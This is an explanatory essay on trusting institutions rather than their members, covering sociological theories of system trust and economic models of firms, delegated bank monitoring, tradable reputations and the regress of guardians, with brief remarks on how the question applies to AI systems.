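# Trusting Institutions Instead of Their Members, and What It Means for AI

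## What it means to trust an institution instead of the people in it

Trusting an institution means depending on a firm, a public body or a set of rules without judging each person who does its work. Most people in large societies do this many times a day. *AI and Trust*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, gives some everyday examples. An airline passenger has usually never met the pilot, but she trusts the airline to put trained and rested pilots in its cockpits on schedule. A diner knows nothing about the cook but trusts the health code that governs the kitchen. Someone sending a parcel across town can ask a friend she knows is reliable or pay the post office, whose staff are strangers to her. The parcel may well arrive either way, but asking friends does not scale to a worldwide delivery network.

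Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is trust in someone's character and intentions, and it draws on morals and reputation. Social trust is the expectation that people, including strangers, will act reliably and predictably, and it draws on laws and on security technologies that constrain behaviour. Social trust scales better because people don't have to know each other. Schneier supposes that a fast-food chain staffed by teenagers probably serves safer food than an expensive restaurant, since company procedures guide every step, though he offers no figures. He also warns that rules that work at scale mostly don't account for context, and that any prejudice in them affects everyone they cover.

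These categories overlap. Schneier gives Uber as an example of social trust, but drivers and passengers feel safe with each other partly because both compete for star ratings, which are a form of reputation. The management scholars Bachmann and Inkpen (2007), in *Trust and Institutions*, go further and count a company's reputation as an institution. A clearer distinction is whether people trust a particular person or an arrangement that shapes how many people behave.

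### First-order and second-order trust

Most definitions of trust share two parts. The person who trusts accepts being vulnerable to another party and has an expectation about how that party will behave. Bachmann and Inkpen define trust as a decision to rely on another party at the risk of injury or loss if that party proves untrustworthy. The sociologist Guido Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, puts more weight on the expectation. For him, trust always includes a leap of faith, in which the person who trusts cannot remove the uncertainty and acts as if things had already turned out well.

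Trust requires both vulnerability and a favorable expectation. A hostage is vulnerable to her captors but does not trust them. A buyer who has tested every part of a machine before paying expects it to work but is hardly vulnerable. Lewis and Weigert (1985) argue in *Trust as a Social Reality* that someone who knew everything would not need to trust, and that someone who knew nothing could gamble but could not trust.

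Reliance involves less than trust. To rely on something is to depend on it to behave predictably, without attributing goodwill or commitment to it, as people do with alarm clocks and tide tables. The two words overlap in the literature, since Bachmann and Inkpen use "rely" in their definition of trust, but the difference between them is important later in this report.

First-order trust is placed directly in the person, machine or part that does the work. Second-order trust is placed in a firm, rule or mechanism that selects, constrains or vouches for those who do the work. A passenger who boards a plane because she knows the pilot and thinks highly of him has first-order trust. If she boards because of the airline's name, her trust is second-order. She still expects the pilot to land the plane, but she would expect the same of any other pilot in that cockpit. A rough test is whether replacing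 the worker would change someone's willingness to depend on the work. If only replacing the institution would change it, the trust is second-order.

The label "second-order trust" has no settled meaning, and similar phrases refer to other things. Lewis and Weigert borrow the expression "trust in trust" from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to describe how each person trusts partly on the assumption that others do too. That could happen without an institution, as when each person in a village trusts a healer because the others do. Möllering writes of a "higher-order problem of trust" that comes with routines. Parents who send a child to school each morning do not worry each time about the bus drivers and teachers, but they have to trust that the routine will keep working and that the people in it will not depart from it. Möllering's usage is close to the one in this report, except that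 "second-order trust" here names a practice rather than a problem.

### Firms, rules and mechanisms

The institutions in these examples are of different kinds. An airline is a firm. It can hire, dismiss, apologise, pay damages and change its policy, and its interests may conflict with those of its customers. A health code is a rule. It can't act by itself, so a diner who trusts it expects most kitchens to comply and some official to act when one does not. Uber's tracking and ratings form a mechanism, a technical arrangement that makes misconduct difficult to commit or easy to see. Online auctions also depend on mechanisms. Bachmann and Inkpen observe, without giving a rate, that very little cheating occurs there, even though buyers and sellers rarely meet and both know the other could cheat.

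In practice, firms, rules and mechanisms are mixed. An airline, for example, works under aviation law and fits its cockpits with warning devices. The distinction is still useful because each fails in a different way. A firm can decide to cut corners, a rule can stay on the books after enforcement has stopped, and clever users can game a mechanism whose designers meant well.

An institution can be the thing someone trusts, or it can make trust possible between other people. Lewis and Weigert give an example of each, although they put both under the same heading. In the first, a shopper buys an appliance from a salesperson she has never seen before, because the salesperson represents a corporation that gives a warranty. She is trusting the corporation. In the second, two strangers agree on the sale of a house, each knowing that the state will enforce the contract if necessary. The state is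 not a party to the sale, but as guarantor it makes it possible for the buyer and seller to trust each other.

Bachmann and Inkpen use the term "institution-based trust" only for this guarantor role and explicitly exclude trust in institutions. Following Luhmann, they argue that contract law works best in the background. Both sides vaguely know that sanctions exist, so their expectations align before any dispute starts. Once someone has to sue, the law has already failed to do its job efficiently, because a lawsuit is slow and expensive and may end the relationship it was supposed to protect. In a joint venture, they argue, the possibility of legal recourse makes managers from the two companies more willing to take the first risk when they meet, and its influence fades as they get to know each other.

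Möllering doubts that the roles are so clearly separate. He argues that strangers must already trust an institution before it can make them trust each other. That seems right, because a house buyer who believes that every judge takes bribes would not be reassured by a contract. Bachmann and Inkpen's distinction still holds as a difference in what people think about. The buyer thinks about the seller, and she trusts the courts so habitually that she may notice that trust only when she loses it.

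### Luhmann, Zucker and Giddens

Three sociologists gave the idea its present shape. The earliest was Luhmann, whose book on trust came out in German in 1968 and is now available in English as half of *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017). He starts from the premise that the future holds far more possibilities than anyone can consider. Trust reduces this complexity because a person who trusts acts as if some of those possibilities will not occur, and so becomes able to act at all.

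In small societies, people mostly place this kind of trust in other people. Large societies need what Luhmann called system trust, and his main example is money. As Möllering reports the argument, someone who trusts in the value of money assumes that a system is functioning and trusts in that function, not in people. System trust grows through repeated good experience and relies on the belief that everyone else trusts the system too. People don't have to understand central banking, as long as they trust that the system has built-in controls and that experts keep them working.

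Lewis and Weigert add Luhmann's explanation of why system trust feels so different from trust in a friend. Friends share an emotional bond, and the pain that betrayal would cause them both protects the relationship. System trust has little of this. Its base is "presentational", meaning that people go on trusting as long as everything appears to be in proper order. This makes system trust easy to maintain, but it is also an obvious weakness, because an institution can keep up appearances after it has stopped doing its job properly.

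In *Production of Trust*, the American sociologist Lynne Zucker (1985) studied the United States economy between 1840 and 1920 and distinguished three sources of trust. Process-based trust comes from a particular partner's past dealings, known first-hand or by reputation, and does not extend to anyone outside the relationship. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as a shared family background or ethnicity. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures, either through membership of a profession or association or through intermediaries such as banks, bureaucracies and legal regulation. Zucker argued that institution-based trust became increasingly necessary over this period.

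In Zucker's account, institutions work mainly by giving people a common set of expectations, and Möllering warns against reading them as enforcers. A depositor and a bank clerk both know what a deposit is, what the clerk may do with it and what would be unusual. That shared understanding makes the transaction possible before anyone thinks of the bank regulator.

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, first published in 1990, Giddens (2016) wrote about trust in "abstract systems" and looked more closely at how people come into contact with them. According to Möllering's summary, patients learn to trust or distrust the medical system largely through meeting doctors, nurses and midwives. Giddens called the places where such meetings happen "access points". At these points, people deal in person with a system that is otherwise faceless, and staff take care over how they behave in order to quiet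 doubts about what happens out of sight. The public accepts the system for practical purposes but keeps some scepticism.

Access points complicate the airline example. A passenger's second-order trust may depend on a calm voice over the loudspeaker and a cabin crew that seems competent. So second-order trust still involves judging people. It may only change which people get judged, and passengers often don't see the people whose work decides whether the plane is safe, such as the mechanics.

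### Trust or mere reliance

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "trust" applies to institutions. Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay shaped much of the later discussion, held that trust differs from reliance because it depends on another's goodwill. We can feel betrayed when a person we trusted fails us, but only disappointed when an alarm clock does. By this standard an airline is a poor candidate for trust, since a corporation has no feelings towards its passengers. Schneier, who is not a philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that companies are services and that treating them as friends is a category error, which he expects people to repeat with AI.

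Luhmann later took back part of his vocabulary. His 1988 essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann 2000) separates trust from confidence. People have confidence when they do not consider any alternative, as when they leave the house in the morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose a risk they could have avoided, such as buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in the apartment. People blame something outside themselves when their confidence is disappointed, but regret their own choice when their trust is. He concluded that taking part in the economy or in politics "requires confidence, but not trust".

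Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence by whether a person has a choice, so people can have either in an institution. He allows that a visit to the doctor can be a risky decision or a matter of unavoidable confidence in the medical system, depending on how the patient sees it. He also allows that elections may turn political confidence into trust, at least for the winning side. A passenger who could have flown with another carrier trusts her airline in this sense, but her reliance on the national currency is closer to confidence because she mostly has no choice about using it.

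The social philosopher Adam Seligman draws the boundary elsewhere. Möllering reports his view that people in well-defined roles inspire confidence, and that trust becomes an issue only where roles are open to negotiation. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) similarly argues that people need trust when they cannot predict behaviour, for instance because no system could impose sanctions. If so, a health code removes the need for trust rather than extending the diner's trust to the cook.

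Defenders of institutional trust can reply by basing trust on commitment instead of goodwill. The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone is to take her to have a commitment and to rely on her to meet it. Even if a corporation can't feel goodwill, it makes commitments through tickets, warranties and account terms, and people resent it when it breaks them. Lewis and Weigert describe the indignation people feel when doctors perform needless surgery on old people to collect public insurance money, or when judges take kickbacks. They think the abuse of trust provokes this indignation much more than the illegality does. But these examples don't clearly show trust in institutions, because people may be angry at the individual doctors and judges rather than at medicine and the courts.

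If an institution can earn only reliance, a passenger needs to know the airline's accident record and incentives, but not its motives. When the airline fails, she should look for a repair or another carrier. If an institution can deserve trust in the fuller sense, a good record is not enough. An airline that maintained its engines only because inspectors were watching would be reliable for the time being, but it might stop when they left. The dispute also affects what institutions could be made of. If reliance is enough, an arrangement of parts with no good intentions anywhere in it might do everything an institution needs to do.

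Second-order trust, as defined above, means accepting vulnerability and expecting certain conduct, whatever the reason for that expectation. It covers both a passenger who thinks her airline is honourable and one who thinks it is merely well regulated.

### What divides the positions

An airline spares its passengers the work of judging pilots, but somebody still has to judge the airline. People disagree about whether relying on an institution leaves them with fewer trust relationships, meaning relationships in which they depend on parties whose conduct they must judge or monitor, or only moves the burden to where they are less likely to see it. The disagreement stems from the regress problem: if an inspector checks the kitchen, who checks the inspector? The sociologist Susan Shapiro saw an endless chain of such checks, but Luhmann did not.

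An institution might be dependable because of its rules and incentives, in which case its members could be fairly untrustworthy, or because the members themselves are trustworthy. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) asks, as an engineer, whether a system with integrity can come from parts that lack it, and thinks the answer is not obvious. A more empirical question is whether the signs people rely on, such as a brand, a certificate or an inspection grade on the door, have much to do with the quality of the work.

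AI complicates this because it is unclear whether an AI system corresponds to the pilot or to the airline. Someone who relies on an AI system might trust the company that makes it and the regulators who oversee that company, or an organisation of many AI agents that check one another. Or she might conclude that neither is enough unless each system is itself trustworthy.

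## The case that institutions reduce the trust people need

The simplest argument for relying on institutions is that they reduce the number of trust relationships people need. If 200 workers sell their services directly to 1,000 customers, any customer may come to depend on any worker, which makes up to 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 trust relationships. If a firm employs all the workers, each customer has to judge only the firm, and the firm has to judge each worker, so the number falls to 1,000 + 200 = 1,200. In general, n customers and m workers have up to n × m trust relationships when they deal directly and n + m when they deal through a firm.

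The words "up to" are needed because most customers would only ever meet a few of the workers. But a passenger seldom knows in advance which pilot will fly her plane, so without an airline she would have to be ready to judge any of them. The gap also widens as a market grows. Hiring another 200 workers adds 200 relationships if there is a firm and 200,000 if there isn't. This fits Zucker's argument that Americans came to need institution-based trust as their economy expanded. In a very small market, a firm may save nothing, since two customers and two workers have four relationships either way. Similarly, a patient who only ever sees one doctor gains nothing on this count when the doctor joins a clinic.

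The same step works one level up. Suppose there are 50 such firms, each with 200 workers, and the 1,000 customers might use any of them. If customers judge the firms directly, they need 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 relationships. If a regulator checks the firms and customers trust the regulator, 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 are enough. The totals below also include the firms' 10,000 workers.

| Arrangement | Trust relationships | Parties each customer must judge |
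|---|---|---|
| Customers judge workers | 1,000 × 10,000 = 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Customers judge firms, and firms judge workers | 50,000 + 10,000 = 60,000 | 50 |
| Customers judge a regulator, which checks firms, and firms judge workers | 1,000 + 50 + 10,000 = 11,050 | 1 |

Someone still has to judge the regulator, which is the regress problem again. Even below that level, having fewer judgments to make doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. Checking workers might cost the firm more than it saves the customers, or the firm might check them badly and keep the money. Economists have studied both possibilities, mostly without using the word "trust".

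### One contract in place of many

Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production, as economists of his day held. Inside a firm, a workman who moves from one department to another usually does so because someone tells him to. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange.

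A firm reduces the number of contracts workers need. Without one, each worker would need an agreement with every other worker whose help he required. For 200 workers who all depend on each other, that is 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 agreements. In a firm, each worker signs one agreement, with the employer. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz later described the firm in nearly the same way. In a passage quoted in Kling's *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms*, they say that a central party holds a set of two-sided contracts, which replace a many-sided contract among everyone who contributes. They were describing team production, where it is very hard to measure what each member added. Similarly, a diner with a bad meal can't tell whether the cook, the supplier or the dishwasher was at fault, but she doesn't need to, because she can hold the restaurant responsible.

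In the employment contract Coase describes, the worker agrees to obey the employer's directions within certain limits, and the contract states little besides those limits. This suits an employer who can't foresee what she will want done next year. But it also leaves the worker exposed to whatever she decides within the limits, so the contract requires more trust than each of the many contracts it replaces.

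Coase also explained why one giant firm does not run everything. As a firm grows, each extra transaction tends to cost more to manage, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. Both problems get worse when the transactions are more spread out or more varied. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. Counting n + m leaves this out, since it means assuming that the firm's two-hundredth worker is no harder to supervise than its first.

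A further difficulty, raised by Milgrom and Roberts (1990), is that a firm's total costs don't generally divide into the cost of making things and the cost of arranging exchanges. For example, a restaurant chain that standardises its recipes so that managers can check the cooks also changes the food. Coase's followers usually separate the two costs, then look for the arrangement with the cheapest exchanges. Coase's theory is a good reason to expect fewer relationships inside firms, but it doesn't include an estimate of the saving, and it assumes that the party in the middle does its job.

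### What it costs to keep a bank honest

Douglas Diamond's *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984) explains banks as a way for many savers to have one party check borrowers on their behalf. His *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996) explains the theory through a worked example.

A borrower needs $1 million for a project that will return $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2. Everyone knows these odds, but only the borrower sees the result, and he can keep whatever he does not report. He has to raise the money from 10,000 savers who have $100 each and want an expected return of 5 percent.

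The borrower would report no profits if the savers were owed a share of them, so they can instead demand a fixed sum and close the business if he pays less. Diamond assumes closure leaves nothing for anybody. The savers are then paid only in the good case, so the sum f must satisfy 0.8 × f = $1.05 million, which gives f = $1,312,500, or interest of 31.25 percent. In the bad case the borrower can't pay, and the savers destroy a project worth $1 million. This happens one time in five, so the expected loss is $200,000.

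Checking the borrower would avoid this loss. A lender who knew that the project had returned only $1 million could accept that amount and leave the business open. Checking costs $200, far less than $200,000. But each of the 10,000 savers would have to do it, at a total cost of $2 million, or twice the loan. Each saver has only $100 at stake, so none would spend $200 on checking.

If the savers appoint a banker, someone pays the $200 only once. The savers can't see whether the banker really checked, however, or what he found. Making him behave has a cost of its own, which Diamond calls the delegation cost. He writes K for the cost of one check, m for the number of lenders, S for the loss that checking avoids and D for the delegation cost per borrower. A bank is worth having when

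K + D ≤ min(S, m × K).

Checking once and keeping the checker honest must together cost no more than either never checking or having everyone check.

Diamond keeps the banker honest by having depositors treat him as they would have treated the borrower. The bank promises them a fixed sum, and they close it if it pays less. They don't need to know anything about the bank's loans, only whether they have been paid the promised sum.

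This fails if the bank makes only one loan. Depositors want $1.05 million on average, so the bank must promise them more than $1 million. When the project returns only $1 million, the bank can't pay and has to close. This happens exactly as often as the borrower's business would have closed without the bank, so the bank saves the depositors nothing.

Now suppose the bank uses $2 million from 20,000 savers to make two loans, and the two projects succeed or fail independently. It charges each borrower $1,188,750 and promises depositors a total of $2,187,500.

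| Outcome | Probability | Bank collects | Left for the banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both borrowers pay in full | 0.64 | $2,377,500 | $190,000 |
| One pays in full, the other pays $1 million | 0.32 | $2,188,750 | $1,250 |
| Both pay $1 million | 0.04 | $2,000,000 | nothing, and the bank closes |

The good loan now covers the bad one, so the bank fails only when both projects do badly. Depositors receive their $2,187,500 with probability 0.96, which gives them the expected $2.1 million they require.

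The $1,250 is set to give the banker a reason to check the borrowers. Checking both costs him $400 and earns him something only when exactly one loan goes bad, which has probability 0.32. Since 0.32 × $1,250 = $400, he would do better to skip the checks if the amount were any smaller. This requirement sets the interest rate on the loans at 18.875 percent, far below 31.25 percent, and the savers still expect to earn their 5 percent.

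The bank has a 4 percent chance of closing, which would destroy $2 million, so the expected loss is $40,000 on each of its two loans. The banker also expects a profit of $60,800 per loan after paying for the checks. With the $200 check, the delegation cost is $101,000 per loan, about half of the $200,000 that checking saves. (Diamond's article gives $140,800 because it adds the closure cost of both loans to the profit on one, but using the bank saves money on either figure.) The banker's profit, the larger part of the cost, is a transfer from borrowers rather than waste.

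Both parts shrink as the bank makes more loans. With many independent loans, the share that goes bad each year hardly varies, so the bank can set its rates to cover the losses and almost never fails. The profit needed to keep the banker working also approaches zero. The expected cost of borrowing then approaches 5.02 percent, made up of the savers' 5 percent and 0.02 percent for the $200 check.

This is the most precise result in favour of second-order trust. In one way it is stronger than the count, because Diamond's depositors rightly don't monitor their bank at all, while the count assumes that each customer still has to judge the firm.

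This result depends on the loans being independent. If the two projects always did badly together, the two-loan bank would close one time in five, just like the bank with one loan. Diamond says that real defaults are positively correlated and that no bank has unlimited loans. In 1996, soon after the United States dropped its ban on interstate banking, he still expected banks to become more stable by spreading their loans across the country. But in the crisis that began in 2007, mortgage borrowers in many states defaulted together. Groups of AI agents that share a flaw could also fail together.

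The depositors' threat also has to be real, because a banker who expects the government to rescue him has less reason to check borrowers. The savers in the example know the odds on every project before they hand over their money, but real depositors don't. Diamond advises banks to avoid or hedge risks that their checking can't reduce, such as a general change in interest rates, because bearing those risks doesn't make the banker more careful.

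### A name that outlives its owners

Passengers who are unhappy with an airline can stay away, and that may be enough even though they can't close it. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, set out to explain how people can trust a firm even though its owners and managers change.

The argument begins with a game between a seller and a customer. In each round, the customer decides whether to trust the seller. If she doesn't, neither gains anything. If she does, the seller can honour her trust and earn 10, or abuse it and earn 15. Abuse leaves her worse off than if she had stayed away. If they played only once, the seller would take the 15. The customer can predict this, so she stays away, and both miss a trade that would have benefited them.

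Repetition changes this if customers refuse to deal with a seller who has ever abused trust. The seller then compares 15 now and nothing afterwards with 10 in every round. How the two compare depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is lower for an impatient seller and for one who may soon be out of business. Honouring trust for ever is worth

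10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

This is at least 15 when δ is at least 1/3, so a seller who values next round's income at a third or more of its face value will be honest. The threshold rises as abusing trust pays more relative to honouring it. The course notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) use payoffs of 1 for honouring and 2 for abusing, which raises the threshold to 1/2. If abuse paid ten times as much as honesty, it would be 0.9.

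The argument so far assumes that the seller never retires. A seller who does retire has nothing to lose by taking the 15 in her last round. Kreps solved this by attaching the reputation to the firm's name instead of the person. Each owner buys the name from the previous owner at a price p, trades under it for one round and sells it on. If she honours trust, she gets p back and keeps 10. If she abuses it, the name becomes worthless and she keeps 15 − p. Honouring trust therefore earns her more as long as the name costs more than 5.

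The name acts as a deposit that the owner forfeits if she cheats. The size of the deposit depends on what successors will pay for the name. Suppose they compete until the price equals everything the name can earn, 10 / (1 − δ), and an owner waits one round for her successor's money. Cheating then gains her 5 and costs her δ × 10 / (1 − δ) in lost resale value. The two are equal when δ is 1/3, the same threshold as before, so an owner who stays for one round has the same reason to be honest as one who stays for ever.

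This fits the test for second-order trust from the previous section, because replacing the owner doesn't change the customer's willingness to deal with the firm. It also fills the gap in Coase's employment contract. In *A Retrospective*, Itoh (2016) describes how Kreps applied the idea to workers, who accept an employer's authority over matters no contract could foresee because the employer wants to keep a reputation for fair dealing. Itoh stresses that the reputation belongs to the firm only if a succession of short-lived employers act in the firm's name and each has a stake in protecting that reputation.

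This works only if customers learn about abuse and agree that it was abuse. That is hard when something happens that nobody planned for, as when a volcanic eruption grounds an airline's planes for a week and the airline must decide who gets a hotel room. Kreps thought corporate culture helps because it consists of simple principles that people inside the firm know in advance, so they can tell whether their superiors have kept to them. He also wrote in his introduction that economists still lacked the tools for dealing with the unforeseen.

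It must also be hard for a cheat to start again under a new name. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, studied residential plumbing firms and found that a firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the average was 133.2 percent more likely to change its name. Some customers were therefore judging an established firm by a new name that had no record.

The argument's main weakness is that a name is valuable only because people believe it is. If customers expect every seller to cheat, no one will pay for a name, which gives every seller a reason to cheat. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, consider this a shortcoming of Kreps's model because it allows worthless names as easily as valuable ones. Kreps (1990) calls the honest outcome the most fragile one the game allows. The model therefore shows that a firm can have a reputation that its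 members could not, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### When the name changes hands

Kreps's sellers are equally able and differ only in what they choose to do, but customers also worry about ability. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, use a restaurant to separate the two problems. A chef may lack talent, or may have talent but buy cheap ingredients. The threat of losing business can lead a chef to buy better ingredients but can't make a chef talented.

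*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) addresses the problem of ability. In its model, a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past performance, and customers can't see when the name passes to a new owner. Under these conditions, there is always an active market for names. This supports part of Kreps's account, since a good name keeps its value after the people who earned it have left.

But Tadelis also proved that good names never go only to good owners. Hakenes and Peitz explain that less able newcomers have an extra reason to buy a reputation, because they can't build one by doing good work as able newcomers can. Customers in the model know this and adjust what they pay. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) shows in a related model that when names are for sale, a successful firm earns a smaller premium while it is working and recovers the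 difference only when it sells up.

A sale need not be secret for customers to be right to keep trusting a business. Hakenes and Peitz studied the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients readily notice a new doctor. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees and are more willing to leave, but one guide for doctors put the share who switch after a sale at only 30 percent on average. In Hakenes and Peitz's model of this market, patients are right to stay. A bad doctor who buys a practice with many privately insured patients loses many of them after the first treatment, while a good doctor keeps them, so good doctors outbid bad ones. This sorting fails in Tadelis's market but works here because a practice's reputation depends on its own patients' experience, which soon reveals a new owner's quality.

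It is less clear whether people gain from a trade in names. Filipovich (2000) asked whether being able to sell a name stops sellers from cheating late in their careers, and found in several model economies that it does not improve outcomes and can make them worse. Marvel and Ye found that when entering the market is expensive, customers and firms together do better if the law forbids the sale of names, but when entry is cheap, a trade in names can help by keeping out some less able firms. Legal rules also differ. The United States forbids selling a trademark apart from the right to make the product it identifies, while the international TRIPS agreement on intellectual property lets an owner sell the mark alone.

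A name is therefore better evidence for a customer when new owners soon reveal their quality, as doctors do, than when a buyer can profit from the name for years. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis make a similar point more generally, listing four things that determine how well reputation works: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn from results, how much the seller values future business, and how strongly demand responds to reputation.

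### The stakes on each relationship

The count ignores that more depends on some relationships than on others. Suppose a customer has $200 at risk, $1 with each of 200 independent workers, and each worker has a 1 percent chance of failing her. She expects to lose $2 and will almost never lose more than a few dollars beyond that. If she instead entrusts the whole $200 to one firm that also has a 1 percent chance of failing, she has one relationship instead of 200, but the same amount at risk and the same expected loss. She now has a 1 percent chance of losing everything, and if that happens, the firm's other 999 customers lose everything on the same day.

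Defenders of institutions can reasonably reply that people can judge one large relationship much more carefully than many small ones. A customer with ten hours could spend three minutes assessing each of 200 workers, or all ten hours assessing the firm that employs them. The firm also leaves a better record. If each worker does 500 jobs a year and one job in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a single worker will cause such a failure about once in 20 years, too rarely for anyone to learn much from it, while the firm will have about ten a year. People comparing two airlines can likewise use evidence that no single pilot's career could provide.

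Size also affects the firm's reasons to be honest. In Kreps's example, a firm with 1,000 customers gains 5 by cheating one of them, but loses the business of all 1,000 if the rest hear of it. Even a very impatient owner would think that a bad bargain. If the firm cheats all 1,000 at once, however, it gains 5,000, and the threshold goes back up to 1/3, the same as for a seller with one customer. A firm's reputation therefore protects customers well against being singled out, but much less against an owner who expects to be out of business soon and has decided to cheat everyone.

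## The objection that trust has only moved to the institution

A customer who relies on one regulator has far fewer parties to judge than one who deals with 10,000 workers, but she gains little if nobody holds the regulator to account. Shapiro (1987) generalised this worry in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, arguing that the people and organisations that watch over strangers are mostly strangers too, so societies often protect trust with measures that require more trust.

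Her account starts with people who act on behalf of others, such as a fund manager who invests someone's pension. The saver has four ways to protect herself, and all of them work badly when the manager is a stranger. She can stay out of the fund, but then she loses its benefits. She can spread her savings over several funds, but then she depends on more strangers. She can look for a manager she knows, but a friendly local adviser may just represent a huge company whose owners keep changing. Or she can write a contract, but she would need to know what a good manager does, and she probably hired one because she doesn't. The fund also serves thousands of other savers, some who want safety and others who want growth, so it couldn't follow everyone's instructions.

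Savers therefore leave the checking to what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust. In the American stock market of the 1980s, these included entry exams, compliance officers at brokerage firms, the exchanges' own rules, outside auditors, state and federal regulators, lawyers looking for cases, and an insurance fund.

A guardian has the same advantages over the saver as the fund manager does. An auditor, for example, knows more than she does, works out of her sight and has to use his own judgment. He may also have reasons to use it badly. Shapiro notes that a single client could provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest but damaging report might put the firm out of business. Companies that issued bonds also paid the agencies that rated them. "So who guards the guardians?" Shapiro asks, and answers, "Trust does." If a regulator supervises the auditors, the saver has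 to trust the regulator, and then whoever supervises the regulator.

### How a safeguard can make things worse

Shapiro also argued that safeguards create new opportunities for abuse. A certificate helps a swindler by making customers less suspicious. Some swindlers sought inspection, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector. Others told investors that an insurance company with a reassuring name had guaranteed their money. The insurer was a shell with no assets, often run by the swindlers themselves, and the trick worked even on cautious people.

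Genuine insurance can do harm too, because a firm with good cover has less reason to be careful. Defenders of insurance reply that insurers set standards, inspect their clients and reward those with good records. Shapiro reports both views but later sides with the critics, arguing that such insurance weakens a firm's internal discipline and makes abuse more likely.

Other safeguards protect people but make the service worse. Moving staff between posts breaks up conspiracies, but it also wastes experience. Rules loose enough to let good agents use their judgment also let bad agents abuse it, and stricter rules limit both. William Ruckelshaus, leaving as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984, complained that Congress had left the agency too little discretion because it wrote environmental laws on the assumption that the agency would not apply them fairly. The criminologist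 Donald Cressey told an accounting conference that strict enough controls would greatly reduce embezzlement, but that very little business would get done.

Having several guardians helps only if they work separately. Suppose three reviewers each miss one fraud in ten. If they all examine the books and their mistakes are unrelated, a fraud gets past all three once in 1,000 times. If only one examines the books and the other two just check for that reviewer's signature, it gets past them once in ten. Shapiro gives an example from the bond market, where overworked credit analysts had no time to study a project and instead checked whether a respectable insurer had guaranteed it. She warns that when institutions depend on one another like this, a single failure can set off a chain of others.

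Most of Shapiro's evidence is examples, many from newspaper reports on American finance, so it shows that guardians can fail but not how often. She admitted that her account was very general, and one question she left open was why people so rarely take the opportunities for abuse she describes.

However many layers of checks a society adds, someone at the top will have nobody above them. But this regress doesn't show that the person at the top is as likely to cheat as a fund manager with no auditor. Luhmann, whom Shapiro quotes, accepted that controlling trust is a full-time job and that everyone else has to rely on the specialists who do it.

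### What one failure takes with it

Even if nobody cheats, giving everything to one firm makes the worst case worse without changing the expected loss, as with the customer's $200 in the previous section. Suppose a retailer has 100 parcels to send. She can give one each to 100 independent couriers, who each have a 1 percent chance of losing it, or give all 100 to one delivery firm, which has a 1 percent chance of losing the whole load, for example in a flood.

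| | 100 couriers | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 parcel | 1 parcel |
| Chance of losing nothing | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing 5 or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | effectively zero | 1% |

If losing ten parcels would bankrupt the retailer, the firm is by far the more dangerous choice, even though it looks better on most days. She can't rely on her own experience to reveal this, because after 50 shipments there is still a 60 percent chance that the firm has never lost a load. A large firm's history provides plenty of evidence about its small mishaps but hardly any about the collapse that would matter most.

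Someone sending a single parcel faces a 1 percent risk either way, so she has no reason to care. The difference matters to anyone whose losses add up, such as a government or an insurer. An insurer that covers the couriers' customers pays a few claims at a time. If it covers the firm's customers, all the claims arrive on the same day, when it is least likely to be able to pay. Insurance, one of Shapiro's guardians, is therefore weakest against the failure of a large institution.

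Workers can also fail together without belonging to a firm. If n workers each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)].

For independent couriers, r is 0 and the result is about 1 parcel. For the firm, r is 1 and the result is about 10. If the couriers all cross the same old bridge and r is only 0.1, the result rises to 3.3. The result therefore depends on whether failures share a cause, and a firm's common warehouse, software and procedures create many such causes.

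A firm can reduce its chance of collapse by spreading its risks, as Diamond's bank does with its loans. But the delivery firm would have to cut that chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13 million to match the couriers' risk of losing ten parcels.

### Replacing a hard problem with an easier one

The regress would do little harm if each guardian were easier to keep honest than the people they watch. In *The social leverage effect*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) model mathematically how this could happen. They argue that an institution can replace a problem that reputation can't solve with one that reputation can solve.

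Lie-Panis's *Guarding the Guardians* gives the example of villages in Tokugawa-era Japan, which shared forests that supplied timber, firewood, thatch and fodder. Each household was tempted to take too much. Villages gave each household a zone, rotated the zones every year and announced the days on which people could harvest. But nobody could see who was cutting wood out of season in a large mountain forest, so villages hired wardens, known as detectives, who patrolled on horseback. A detective could demand cash and sake from a rule-breaker, and the village could impose heavier penalties, in extreme cases banishment.

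The detectives could have taken bribes, but there were only a few of them, they worked in plain view, and everyone knew their duties. So the villagers could notice a corrupt detective much more easily than a neighbour who took an extra bundle of firewood, and a detective who abused the job was likely to damage his reputation.

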